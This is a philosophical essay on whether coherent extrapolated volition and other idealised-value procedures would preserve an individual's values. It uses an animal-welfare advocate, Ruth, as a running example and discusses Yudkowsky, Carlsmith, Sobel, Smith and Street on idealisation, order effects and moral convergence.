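# Would Idealised or Collective Value Procedures Preserve Your Own Values?

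## What the procedures are and what it means to preserve someone's values

Several proposals in ethics and artificial intelligence (AI) design would determine what matters by working out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, then combining the results. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the first goal to give an extremely capable AI. Anyone whose future would depend on such a procedure has reason to wonder whether it would keep or favour their own values.

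Suppose Ruth cares above all about animal suffering. She wants factory farming to end, and she would also like someone to eventually address hunger and parasites in the wild. A group building a very powerful AI asks for her support. They promise that the AI will do what humanity would want if everyone were better informed and wiser, rather than follow opinions the group has programmed in. Ruth knows that most people today eat meat. She has to guess whether wiser versions of those people would care about animals, whether a wiser version of herself still would, and how much her view would count among eight billion.

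### Coherent extrapolated volition

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on a reference site, illustrates the basic idea with a familiar situation. A man asks a friend to bring him orange juice from the refrigerator. She finds only lemonade and brings him that, because she thinks he would want it if he knew what she now knows. She has "extrapolated his volition", which means she has imagined a better-informed version of him and acted on that version's wishes.

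What the man cares about hasn't changed here, since he wanted a drink all along. It is much less clear that two other people described on the same page would only be correcting a mistake about means. One wants revenge on a rival family, but would change his mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The other campaigns against green shoes out of what she takes for goodwill, and would stop if she saw how much of her motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

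Yudkowsky extends the idea to the whole species. Most clauses in his definition describe a change to the person. He supposes that people *knew more*. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, and if Fred knew that, he would ask for box B. Yudkowsky also supposes that people *thought faster*, which he takes to include thinking better. Someone with an elaborate scheme for reaching a banana would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a simple one. He supposes, too, that people *were more the people we wished we were*. Fred plans to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so the AI should leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Finally, Yudkowsky supposes that people *had grown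 up farther together*, so the AI models them as they would develop in each other's company, since that is how people do develop.

"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated volitions agree, and leaves the options open where they diverge. In an example from Arbital, nearly everyone, however well informed, would object to an AI that turned them into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the choice of toppings to people. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them. Yudkowsky allows that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference of 60%, and he thinks it should be easier to block agreement than to create it.

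These rules give Ruth some protection, because a determined minority could stop the AI from doing something cruel. But if idealised humanity disagrees about animals the way it disagrees about pizza, the AI stays out of the matter and leaves animals in whatever condition people keep them, which is not neutral for her. She also cannot count on the rules lasting. Yudkowsky intends CEV only as an "initial dynamic", a first program for finding out what procedure humanity would want next. By the end of the same section, he suggests that a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the starting rules entirely, without compromising.

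Arbital proposes that the AI extrapolate only living humans, so animals have no say of their own. It gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals. If people would decide on reflection that animals deserve a voice, their extrapolated volitions can give animals one. Extrapolated animals might also have preferences that nobody, including Ruth, would welcome. And other people could fairly object if the programmers built one faction's answer into the AI. Ruth's cause therefore depends on what humans would come to want, and she has to use part of her own share of influence to support it.

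### Why anyone would want such a procedure

The standard argument against giving an AI good values directly is a thought experiment about ancient Greece. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine that Archimedes had built a long-lasting AI with a fixed version of the Greek moral code, which accepted slavery. That AI could have preserved slavery permanently. Letting its values drift at random would have been no better, since most random changes to an ethical code are foolish. Archimedes would have needed an AI that could tell moral progress from mere change, even though he could not have said what that progress would be.

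Under CEV, a change in someone's values counts as progress if it comes from learning facts, weighing more arguments or understanding themselves better. The ancient Greeks could have stated this test without knowing which values it would lead to.

Arbital supposes that the Greeks would have told an AI to arrange glorious deaths in battle, and that if they had built CEV and peeked at its results, the lack of such deaths would have horrified them. Yudkowsky expects people now to react similarly. He imagines showing America in 2000 to Americans in 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and he takes it as guaranteed that something in a good future will horrify people today. He lists ordinary practices that later people might regard as crimes, including sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. The chimpanzee example will encourage Ruth.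 But anyone who finds the Greek example persuasive has already conceded that some *starting values*, meaning what people care about now with all its confusions and conflicts, ought to go, without any assurance about whose.

CEV also has a political purpose, because people who disagree about values might still agree on a procedure. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or with a compromise, but both could accept one that weighs the evidence by a sound method. This comparison makes CEV look somewhat more promising than it is, because an electron has one mass, whereas Arbital describes it as unlikely that every human embodies the same implicit moral questions. Two people can both accept CEV because each expects it to vindicate their values, but if their expectations conflict, at least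 one of them will be disappointed.

### Two steps

It helps to separate what happens to one person from what happens between people. Write v(i) for the starting values of person i. An idealisation procedure is a specified change to a person (more facts, more arguments heard, more self-knowledge) after which someone consults that person's attitudes. It turns v(i) into E(v(i)), the person's extrapolated volition. A combination rule C then turns everyone's extrapolated volitions into a single result:

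outcome = C( E(v(1)), E(v(2)), …, E(v(n)) )

C could be a majority vote, a weighted sum or a bargain. In CEV it is the requirement of coherence.

Some theories stop after E. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* equates what is right, for a given person at a given moment, with the result of extrapolating that person. It belongs to a wider family of views called idealising subjectivism. On these views, what is valuable relative to a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value, and it is valuable because that version would value it. According to the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, people often also use "CEV" for one person's idealised wants. That usage is worth avoiding because it obscures the combination rule.

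Ruth can lose some of what she values during idealisation. After hearing every argument, she might conclude that a wild deer's life is worth having despite how it usually ends, and give up half her programme. But not every change of mind is a loss. If she learns that oysters feel nothing and stops campaigning for them, she still cares about suffering as much as before and has only changed her beliefs about oysters. Critics doubt that idealisation would produce only corrections of this kind.

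Ruth's values can also survive idealisation unchanged but lose when the AI combines them with everyone else's. Arbital is hopeful that a vegan or animal-rights activist should not need to seize control of the algorithm to prevent this. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objects should be able to stop it. This seems reasonable for factory farming, provided that other people really are nearly indifferent and the combination rule gives weight to strength of feeling. It does not obviously extend to wild animals, because many people actively want nature left alone, and their idealised selves might oppose Ruth's fairly strongly.

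The two steps partly overlap in CEV. Because people "grow up farther together", other people influence E as well as C. If an idealised majority talks idealised Ruth out of her cause, one could attribute the loss to either step.

### Three standards of preservation

Suppose the AI has run and Ruth wants to know whether it preserved her values. She could mean any of three things.

On the *starting-values standard*, the outcome must serve what she cares about now. On the *idealised-values standard*, it must serve what she would care about after idealisation, E(v(i)). On the *acceptability standard*, it only has to be good enough by her current values, even if she would have chosen something else. Whether it is good enough depends heavily on what it is compared with, such as the world as it is today or the world that would follow if a less scrupulous group built the AI. The table below uses today's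 world.

| What happens | Starting-values standard | Idealised-values standard | Acceptability standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised Ruth still puts animals first. The AI ends factory farming and relieves suffering in the wild. | Met | Met | Met |
| Idealised Ruth still puts animals first. The AI ends factory farming and leaves the wild alone. | Partly met | Partly met | Probably met |
| Idealised Ruth wants farming ended but the wild left alone. The AI does both. | Partly met | Met | Probably met |
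| Idealised Ruth wants the wild left alone. Other people's idealised selves want its suffering relieved, and prevail. | Met | Not met | Met |
| Idealised Ruth loses interest in animals, and so does everyone else. Factory farming expands. | Not met | Met | Not met |

If an AI ends factory farming and leaves wild animals alone, the outcome for animals is the same whatever idealised Ruth thinks. Yet her change of mind turns that outcome from a partial success into a complete one on the idealised-values standard. Other people could even save her present cause when her idealised self would abandon it. The uncomfortable case is the one in which everyone loses interest. A defender of the procedure can correctly tell Ruth that she would approve if she had been through the idealisation, but that gives her a reason to support the project today only if she already trusts the idealisation.

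Yudkowsky relies on the acceptability standard when he considers his own case. He grants that he might be among the 5% of people whose philosophies work out to pure libertarianism, and that by choosing a collective procedure he would then have thrown away his one chance to free humanity. He calls that outcome "Better than being dead." He also denies that a CEV has any moral authority, and he would feel no obligation to change his opinion if it did something he disagreed with.

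Arbital goes further and proposes building a test of acceptability into the AI, because 90% of humanity, even after idealisation, might endorse a world in which they could create artificial people and hurt them. The AI would extrapolate the project's contributors separately and let them vote yes or no on the result for humanity as a whole. They would judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow, not whether they could get something better. If they voted no, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated volitions that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. If they voted no again, it would shut down.

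Ruth would have a say in that vote only to the extent that she had contributed to the project. Because the voters are idealised versions of the contributors, they could approve a result that would appal the contributors as they are today. A check that Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 is closer to the acceptability standard as Ruth would apply it. A "Last Judge", a living person known for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge's present values would matter a great deal, but Ruth is unlikely to be the judge.

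### What a loss means, with and without moral facts

If Ruth's concern for animals disappears, whether she has lost something or learned something depends partly on what moral claims are. Moral realists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines them, think that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. "Robust" realists, as the encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses the term, also think that these facts are objective. This matters here because, if robust realism is true, the values Ruth loses through idealisation may have been mistaken. Idealisation may equally have led her into error, because realism by itself does not guarantee that a given procedure leads towards the truth. Nor must a realist accept that the truth could be just anything. *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021), a reply to Joe Carlsmith's question whether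 it is possible that one should maximise helium, argues that the fundamental truths about what people ought to do could not have been otherwise, so it is unclear in what deep sense the mistaken alternatives are "possible".

Anti-realists, in the sense that matters here, cannot appeal to a standard outside people's attitudes. For an idealising subjectivist, E(v(i)) determines what is valuable relative to Ruth, so she cannot lose anything of value through idealisation as long as the procedure was the right one. Another anti-realist can deny that idealised Ruth has any authority and count the change in her values as a loss. They disagree less when Ruth and her idealised self both put animals first and the combination rule overrides them. Both can then say that she has lost something that matters relative to her, and neither can appeal to an independent moral fact that would make the loss a correction.

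## Whether idealising one person keeps that person's values

Suppose the AI extrapolates Ruth's values alone and acts on the result. No majority can outvote her and she has no one to bargain with, so she can lose her values only during idealisation. This ought to be the safer of the two steps, since it doesn't involve anyone else's values. How safe it is depends on what idealisation does to her values, and on whether she has definite values to preserve.

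Idealising subjectivism is the view on which the result would have authority over Ruth. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, notes that the idealised attitudes could be desires, judgements, commitments or plans, depending on the version. He stresses that these attitudes must be what makes things valuable relative to her. A moral realist could agree that a fully informed Ruth would value the right things, but would say that she had recognised things that were valuable independently of her attitudes.

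The view appeals to people who doubt that value exists independently of anyone's attitudes but think a person can be wrong about what to value. Ruth can want something and still be mistaken, because she might not want it after idealisation.

### Errors about means and changes in ends

Carlsmith uses short cases to illustrate the kinds of mistake that idealisation should correct. Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot that feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in the way he does. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice. Harriet wants a co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she did not want this.

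Only Alfred has straightforwardly made a mistake about means. He wants to make a conscious creature happy, and taking Doggo to the park does not do that. Once he learns this, he can get a real dog and keep the same goal.

Betty's situation is different, because nothing she learns about her motives shows that the cause is bad. She gives up the cause because she dislikes having a value with that history. Ruth might learn that she first stopped eating meat to please a college friend and still choose not to eat it. Idealisation removes Harriet's sadistic desire and keeps her wish to be rid of it. Few people will object, but the procedure has still removed one of her ends to satisfy another of her desires.

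Circular preferences are harder to classify. Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she will pay a small fee to swap a ticket for one she prefers. She starts with a ticket to Los Angeles and pays to swap it for San Francisco, then New York, then Los Angeles again. Carlsmith supposes that on reflection she would rank New York first and Los Angeles last. She can see from the wasted fees that she has to drop one of the three preferences, but not which one, because dropping any of them would stop the losses.

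*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* claims that learning normally changes what people want. The essay describes a hunter-gatherer who cares about killing animals and becoming chief. In other circumstances, he might have been a vegetarian mathematician, curious whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life (a simple simulation on a grid) would eventually go blank. On this account, education would replace his goals, not just make him a better hunter.

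One reader replies that under CEV the idealised person says what he thinks his present self should want, not what he wants for himself, just as someone can recommend a film that he has no wish to see again. Another reader thinks that most of these supposed ends are really means. People try to settle a question about Conway boards because they enjoy the puzzle or want the status, never purely to have settled it, and the hunter may have wanted much the same things.

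Many apparent changes in a person's ends can be redescribed as changes in her means to a more general end, but if that end is too general, real changes in her values will also count as changes of means. If Ruth's end is to relieve suffering, she keeps it when she switches campaigns. But if someone redescribes her end as "doing something worthwhile with her life", she keeps it even when she loses interest in animals and takes up the cello, and she could reasonably complain that this was not what she meant.

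Means can also become ends. The blog Atheist Ethicist (2016) retells the philosopher Peter Railton's story of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill from dehydration. He drinks clear liquids, feels better, and after enough trips comes to want them even when he is not dehydrated. A procedure that traced this desire to its origin would treat the drinks as a means and drop the desire whenever he was well, while one that started from his current desires would keep it. Ruth's feelings about pigs may have a similar history, and she would want to know which procedure the AI was using.

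### An agent with a fixed goal, and a person without one

Some agents' values are easy to preserve through idealisation. Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" in one identifiable place in its design. They can give it more knowledge and intelligence without changing that line, and then check that the line is still there. If u is what Clippy wants and k is what it knows, idealisation changes (u, k) into (u, k*).

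Carlsmith assumes that human values are tangled up with beliefs, feelings and habits, with no separate place of their own, though he allows that this may be a real point of dispute. The procedure turns Ruth's whole psychology, s, into a new state, s*, and her values are whatever attitudes someone finds in s*. An instruction to "improve everything except her values" would need a separate u to protect, but she doesn't have one, and idealisation is supposed to supply it.

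This makes preservation hard even to define. Ruth can still compare the result with what she cares about today, including her conflicting values, as the starting-values standard requires. But if idealising subjectivism is true, she cannot ask whether the procedure found her true values, because its output partly determines what those values are. Clippy's programmers could ask that question, but they wouldn't need idealisation because they could read the line.

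Not every procedure is acceptable. Someone could rewire Ruth's brain until she cared only about eating bricks. But respectable procedures might also leave her with very strange values. No human brain could hold anything like full information, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him a favourite world, filled with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. They are computing something for which Carlsmith has no concept. Galaxy Joe suggests it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

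Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculous mistake. Joe already knows that he would agree if he went through the same process, and he is trying to decide whether that agreement should matter. Ruth would be in the same position, with higher stakes, if galaxy Ruth recommended the lights over ending factory farming.

Less exotic changes raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists, and would do this to Carlsmith, who thinks of himself as an altruist. Or suppose people who spend time in a machine that produces intense bliss come to regard being in it as the highest good. Their brains respond to the machine much as they do to travel, good food or love, only more strongly. An idealisation that included the novel or the machine would change what he valued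 most. Afterwards he would describe the change as an insight, though he might now call it brainwashing or addiction.

One test of brainwashing is whether the method would have worked with any content. If an orator could have convinced Ruth of anything, she should distrust what he did convince her of. But people's attachment to their home towns fails this test too, since they would have loved a different town had they grown up there. The novel passes the test because it works through its content, so someone who considers it corrupting needs another reason to exclude it.

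### Full information and its critics

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure: without reference to the person's attitudes, by the attitudes she has now, or by the attitudes she would have after idealisation. Full information is the most promising candidate of the first kind. Once Ruth knows all the facts, any remaining question about what to value is up to her.

Philosophers had already worked out detailed versions of this idea as accounts of well-being, meaning what is good for a person. Ruth's concern for animals is not mainly about her own well-being, but the method is similar enough that its problems also apply to her case. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, rebuilds these accounts step by step. On the simplest account, something is good for a person if she desires it. This fails when she desires a drug without knowing what it will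 do to her in ten years. So the theorist considers what the person would desire if she were informed about the drug and the alternatives, could understand the information, had experienced the lives open to her, and reasoned well about how to achieve her ends.

The informed version of a person may be too different from the actual person to be a good guide. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves difficult proofs. That self's wish to spend the day on a theorem is poor evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

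Railton's 1986 account avoids this by making the informed self an adviser. Before criticising the account, Zhuang (2025) summarises it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* as the claim that X is good for A if an idealised A, fully rational and fully informed, wants the ordinary A to desire X. The informed mathematician can therefore tell the labourer to ignore theorems, just as someone can recommend a film they have already seen.

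But the adviser needs a standard for adjusting the advice, and Shemmer finds that the account does not supply one. An adviser who wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual self might just be perverse. A theorist could stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which the account was supposed to define.

Shemmer also describes an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and who then wants his ordinary self to convert too. From the ordinary self's standpoint, converting would be unreasonable, even after he hears what his informed self wants. Ruth's informed self could easily undergo a similar conversion. If the facts about nature permit both reverence and horror, her informed self could come to revere it, and would then sincerely advise her to leave wild animals alone.

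Other critics doubt that anyone could be fully informed. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argued that the whole approach is unworkable. In one of his examples, a person would have to experience all the first kisses she might have had in order to compare them, but after the first few she could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* sets out Sobel's argument as a dilemma. An adviser who lives through many lives one after another carries memories into the later ones that the ordinary person would not have. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she judges with different information at different times, and her judgements may conflict.

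Connie Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raised a related problem about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life requires a particular sort of person and develops that character further. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that she might have no character of her own left on which to base a preference.

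These arguments show less than they first appear to. Norlin thinks that Rosati describes hard problems for such an adviser without proving that one is impossible, and points out that her objections do not apply to a more modest standard, such as knowing everything one is capable of knowing. Gwern replies to Sobel that the dilemma only works if the adviser must never err, whereas people compare lives imperfectly all the time. One commenter adds that an account of well-being may leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as the word "bald" leaves some heads unclassified.

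This is a fair defence of full information as a rough guide, but it helps Ruth less, because an imperfect adviser could misjudge or fail to rank the lives and worlds she most wants to know about. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), also remarks that the limits idealisation removes are fundamental to how people come to value things. Perhaps Ruth cares about pigs because she once spent a summer with one. A being who had lived ten thousand lives, including several as a pig farmer, might not be able to care in that way.

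Even if a fully informed adviser could exist, its wishes might have no authority for Ruth. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it appealing that a person's good should depend on something in herself, and Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, thinks the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person living it. Rosati argues that full information breaks this link. An adviser needs empathy to know how it feels to be bluntly criticised. A person with little empathy may be no more moved by that adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be by the cravings of an imaginary chocolate addict.

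Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motivations include her ideals about what sort of person to be. An obtuse person who would like to be kinder therefore has a reason to listen. This seems right, but it would not apply to someone without that wish.

David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks the more basic question of why subjectivists, who think that attitudes make things valuable, should want improved attitudes in place of the ones people have. People have reason to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads, and a charged watch tracks it better. They wouldn't have that reason if the watch's reading determined the time, as subjectivists think attitudes determine value. Enoch accepts that idealised attitudes give more plausible answers, but he thinks that adjusting a theory until it gives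 plausible answers is ad hoc unless there is some other reason for the adjustment.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) argues that subjectivists have a reason to idealise a person's desires. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best will cleanse her palate between flavours to find out what each is really like, even though there is no right answer independent of her liking. Sobel argues that, in the same way, a desire based on a false picture is not really a desire for the thing as it is, and that informing the desire makes it more truly about its object. Enoch disputes Sobel's argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

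Sobel seems to have the stronger argument when it comes to information about the options. His argument gives Ruth a reason to want to know what a deer's life is like before she decides whether it needs her help. It does not justify the further changes that idealisers often include, such as more empathy, coherence or calm. Denny, another of Carlsmith's characters, knows he could expect to save several lives by donating the price of a grand piano, but he still leans towards buying the piano. He would donate the money if he vividly imagined the lives, but he could also vividly imagine the music, and a procedure that had him imagine only one of these would already favour that choice.

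Sobel also discusses Donald Hubin, who would avoid hypothetical desires by starting from what a person actually wants for its own sake and using information only to find the means to it. Ruth would probably choose this version if she wanted to protect her starting values, but it requires a list of what she wants for its own sake, and she doesn't have a definite one.

Carlsmith adds that an ant or a dog with full information would no longer be much like an ant or a dog. Someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog would be unlikely to consult a galaxy-sized version of it. He also doubts that more knowledge could settle conflicts between ends. If Ruth cannot work out from the facts she has now how to weigh animals' freedom against their suffering, it is unclear why she could do so with all the facts.

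### Letting the person choose the procedure

If facts about the world don't determine which procedure to use, perhaps Ruth's own views can. The AI would then use whatever methods of reflection she actually endorses. CEV already relies on this to some extent. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes its formula, which includes the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" as well as the clause about being more the people we wished we were.

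Carlsmith finds several problems with relying on actual attitudes. Ruth may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about deer. She cannot settle this by using the best method of reflection, just as a committee that disagrees about voting rules cannot settle the matter by voting in the best way. It is also unclear why her opinions about method should overrule everything else she cares about. If her favourite method implied that she should abandon animals, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

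Some people would choose a bad procedure. Someone might endorse one that locked in his present beliefs before he had learned much, leaving him permanently ignorant and contented. Ruth could deliberately do something similar by adding a clause that no amount of reflection may reduce her concern for animals. This would preserve her values, but a slave-owner in ancient Greece could have written a similar clause to preserve his. Anyone who wants idealisation to correct the slave-owner will find it hard to justify allowing Ruth's clause.

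The natural response, that he would not choose that procedure if he were better informed, is circular because it appeals to his idealised attitudes, and someone must first decide how to idealise him. One could accept any procedure that the resulting person would endorse, but Carlsmith considers this test far too easy to pass. A person brainwashed into maximising paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing afterwards, believing it had shown him what matters.

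Adding more checks does not help much either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. He then asks why not use a hundred copies or a billion years, and who checks the copies doing the approving.

He ends up treating idealised selves as advisers whom a person may heed or ignore. If none of the versions of himself that he might plausibly become would want to spend their lives eating bricks, that is good evidence that doing so would be a mistake. If they all became villains, he could still refuse to follow them. This is a sensible attitude for someone thinking about her own life, but it gives Ruth little protection against an AI that acts on her extrapolated volition, because the AI could carry out her idealised self's advice before she had a chance to reject it.

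### Order effects and stability

Even if Ruth and the AI's builders agreed on a procedure, it could have more than one result. A common objection to CEV is that one might convince a person of almost anything by choosing the order in which she hears the arguments. Carlsmith has a similar worry about experiences. In ordinary life, someone meets Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, reads the Stoics and befriends libertarians, and he ends up with different values than if he had met someone else. An idealised person eventually reads every book, but the one she reads first may affect what she thinks of the others.

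Defenders of CEV answer that an informed person would know about order effects. Most people dislike the idea that their values depend on the order in which they heard arguments, so Ruth would notice the problem and keep reflecting until her values were stable.

Idealising a person by telling her how she came to hold her views would remove some bad results. If Ruth held a view only because a clever speaker had arranged his points to trick her, and she would disown it on learning this, her idealised self would not hold it. But a person can have more than one stable set of values, and which one she reaches may still depend on where she began.

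Suppose Ruth hears two arguments about wild animals. One is that suffering matters wherever it occurs, so people should relieve it in the wild. The other is that wild animals live in communities of their own, which outsiders have no business managing. Whichever she hears first strikes her as the principle, and she treats the other as a complication. Let x be how strongly she favours intervening, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose also that each round of reflection brings her other opinions a little more into line with the side she already leans towards, so that

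new x = 3x² − 2x³

If the order of the arguments leaves her at 0.6, she moves to about 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80 over the next three rounds and ends up close to 1. If a different order leaves her at 0.4, she moves to 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20 and ends up close to 0. Both ends are stable, meaning that further reflection changes nothing and small doubts fade. Nobody has shown that people follow this rule. The example shows only that reflecting until one's values are stable is not enough to determine a single set of values.

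Telling Ruth about the order effect may not help. If she has settled near 1 and hears that she could have settled near 0, she looks at the question again. But she now finds the case for intervening overwhelming, so she can honestly conclude that the other order would have misled her. Had she settled near 0, she could have concluded the same about the order that led to 1.

Ruth could instead ask the AI to try every order of the arguments and combine the results. Twenty arguments can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways, though a superintelligence might be able to try them all. But it would still have to decide whether to average the resulting versions of Ruth, let them vote, or pick one at random. So she would need a rule for combining them, even though no one else's values are involved.

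Reflection might also never settle. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries and being married if he does not. Bykvist is discussing how to measure well-being, but an idealised person could likewise keep reflecting without ever reaching a stable view if adopting either of two outlooks made the other look better.

The defender can still hope that most orders and most reasonable procedures produce much the same values. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, but it is an empirical guess about minds that nobody has observed.

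### Which values are likeliest to survive

No one has idealised a person in the way these proposals require, so we have to rely on arguments to judge which of Ruth's values are most likely to survive. People are also poor at predicting how they themselves will change. Still, some of her values look much safer than others.

Her conviction that agony is bad is probably the safest. It rests on her own experience, on sympathy and on most of the ethical theories she has heard of, so she would still hold it without any one of these. She also knows fairly well what pain is like, so full information would have less to correct. Values are also safer when a person is glad to have them. If Ruth approves of her own compassion, an idealisation that makes her more like the person she wishes to be will tend to strengthen it.

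Much of her practical programme is less likely to survive idealisation, though she may not mind. If new facts change her opinions about which reforms would help, she keeps the ends those reforms were meant to serve, as she did with the oysters. She also keeps her ends when she drops a campaign that she would gladly give up for a better one.

Some values depend on ignorance or on a limited life, and idealisation could easily destroy them. Curiosity is one example, because people enjoy finding things out only while there are things they don't know. An adviser who remembers that pleasure might tell Ruth to leave some things undiscovered, but an idealised Ruth who no longer felt drawn to it might not think to. Attachments that began by accident, to one dog or one valley, are also vulnerable if the procedure discounts feelings she would have had for any other dog or valley. A procedure that took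 her as she is would keep these attachments.

It is hardest to predict how an idealised Ruth would weigh her values against each other. She will very probably still think that suffering is bad, but she has to decide how much it matters compared with freedom, wildness and other people's projects. Facts and consistency won't settle this, though the order in which she hears the arguments could. If Ruth mainly wants someone to take animal suffering seriously, she can let the AI idealise her fairly freely. If she is already certain that it comes before everything else, she has more to lose, and would do better to ask for a modest procedure that corrects her facts and leaves her priorities alone as far as it can.

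## Whether different people's idealised values would agree

Ruth's neighbour Tom raises pigs for slaughter and sees nothing wrong with it. Suppose the AI idealises both of them. If idealised Tom and idealised Ruth want the same things for pigs, and everyone else's idealised self agrees, then combining their values requires nobody to compromise, because almost any rule for combining them will give the answer they share.

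People can have similar minds without agreeing about how the world should go, which is the kind of agreement needed here. If Tom and his brother each want the family farm for himself, they may be alike in every relevant way and still be in conflict.

### Reasons to expect agreement

Yudkowsky gave a biological reason in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Complex machinery, in the brain as in the eye, needs many genes that work together, and natural selection cannot favour a gene that is useful only alongside others until those others are common. Suppose a piece of mental machinery needs six genes, and each occurs independently in 10% of people. Only one person in a million (0.1⁶) has all six, so selection can barely favour the combination. Complex machinery in a sexually reproducing species should therefore be nearly universal. If this is right, Tom's brain has the same basic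 equipment for sympathy and fairness as Ruth's.

Yudkowsky accordingly treats most moral disputes between humans as disagreements about a shared subject. He even includes disputes with psychopaths who, if fully informed, would take a pill that gave them ordinary concern for others, though nobody knows how many psychopaths would take it.

The genetic argument also doesn't rule out differences in degree. Everyone has legs, but some people's are much longer. Similarly, a gene that slightly strengthens sympathy can work without other rare genes, so some people can have it while others lack it. Upbringing adds further differences. Tom may have as much sympathy as Ruth but have learned to extend it to dogs, while she has not.

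Another reason for optimism is that many moral disputes rest on factual ones. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on whether a future society would aim at what is good, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Similarly, Tom may believe that pigs hardly notice how they live. If so, idealisation would correct that belief, and he might join Ruth's campaign.

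People who agree on the facts and still disagree about values would show the limits of this explanation. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought he had found such a case, which he reported in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children in Arizona caught birds and played with them on strings so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and the adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but did not find one. He may have missed something, since it is hard to be sure that two cultures see an act in the same way. But his case gives some reason to doubt that knowing the facts would lead everyone to Ruth's view of animals.

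*The Moral Problem* (1994), by Michael Smith, makes the most ambitious philosophical case for agreement. Smith holds that a person has reason to do in a given situation what a fully rational version of her would want her to do in it. Someone is fully rational if she has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates well, which includes making her desires more unified and coherent. He claims that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. A person's tastes can count as part of her situation, so the claim allows someone who likes anchovies to order a different pizza from someone who doesn't.

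Smith points to disputes that argument has helped to settle, such as the one over slavery. He also thinks some stubborn disagreements persist because people defer to an authority instead of reasoning. He claims both that people who argue about morality presuppose that fully rational people would agree and that fully rational people really would agree, but these claims need different support. Ruth and Tom may well presuppose agreement whenever they argue over the fence, and they could both be wrong. Smith accepts that if rational people would not agree, there would be no reasons of the kind that moral talk assumes.

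### Dependence on starting points

Sharon Street doubts that rationality could make different people's values agree. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues that evolution deeply influenced what people are inclined to value. If humans had evolved more as lions did, males might have felt that the situation called for killing another male's offspring. Even if they then reflected with great care, they would have started from different values than ours.

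Street later developed Humean constructivism, on which a person's reasons follow from her own evaluative attitudes, together with the facts and whatever those attitudes commit her to. A person can use logic and information to discover that two of her values conflict or that a plan will not work, but not to derive an end that nothing in her starting attitudes supports. Street accepts that there could be an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people and makes no mistake of fact or logic. More information would make him better at torturing people without changing that aim.

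In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) raises five objections to the supposed strengths of Street's theory. Those strengths include needing no substantive moral assumptions and still allowing people to be mistaken about what they ought to do. Even if the objections succeed, they don't show that idealised people would agree, so Caligula is a problem for Smith whether or not Street is right about what reasons are.

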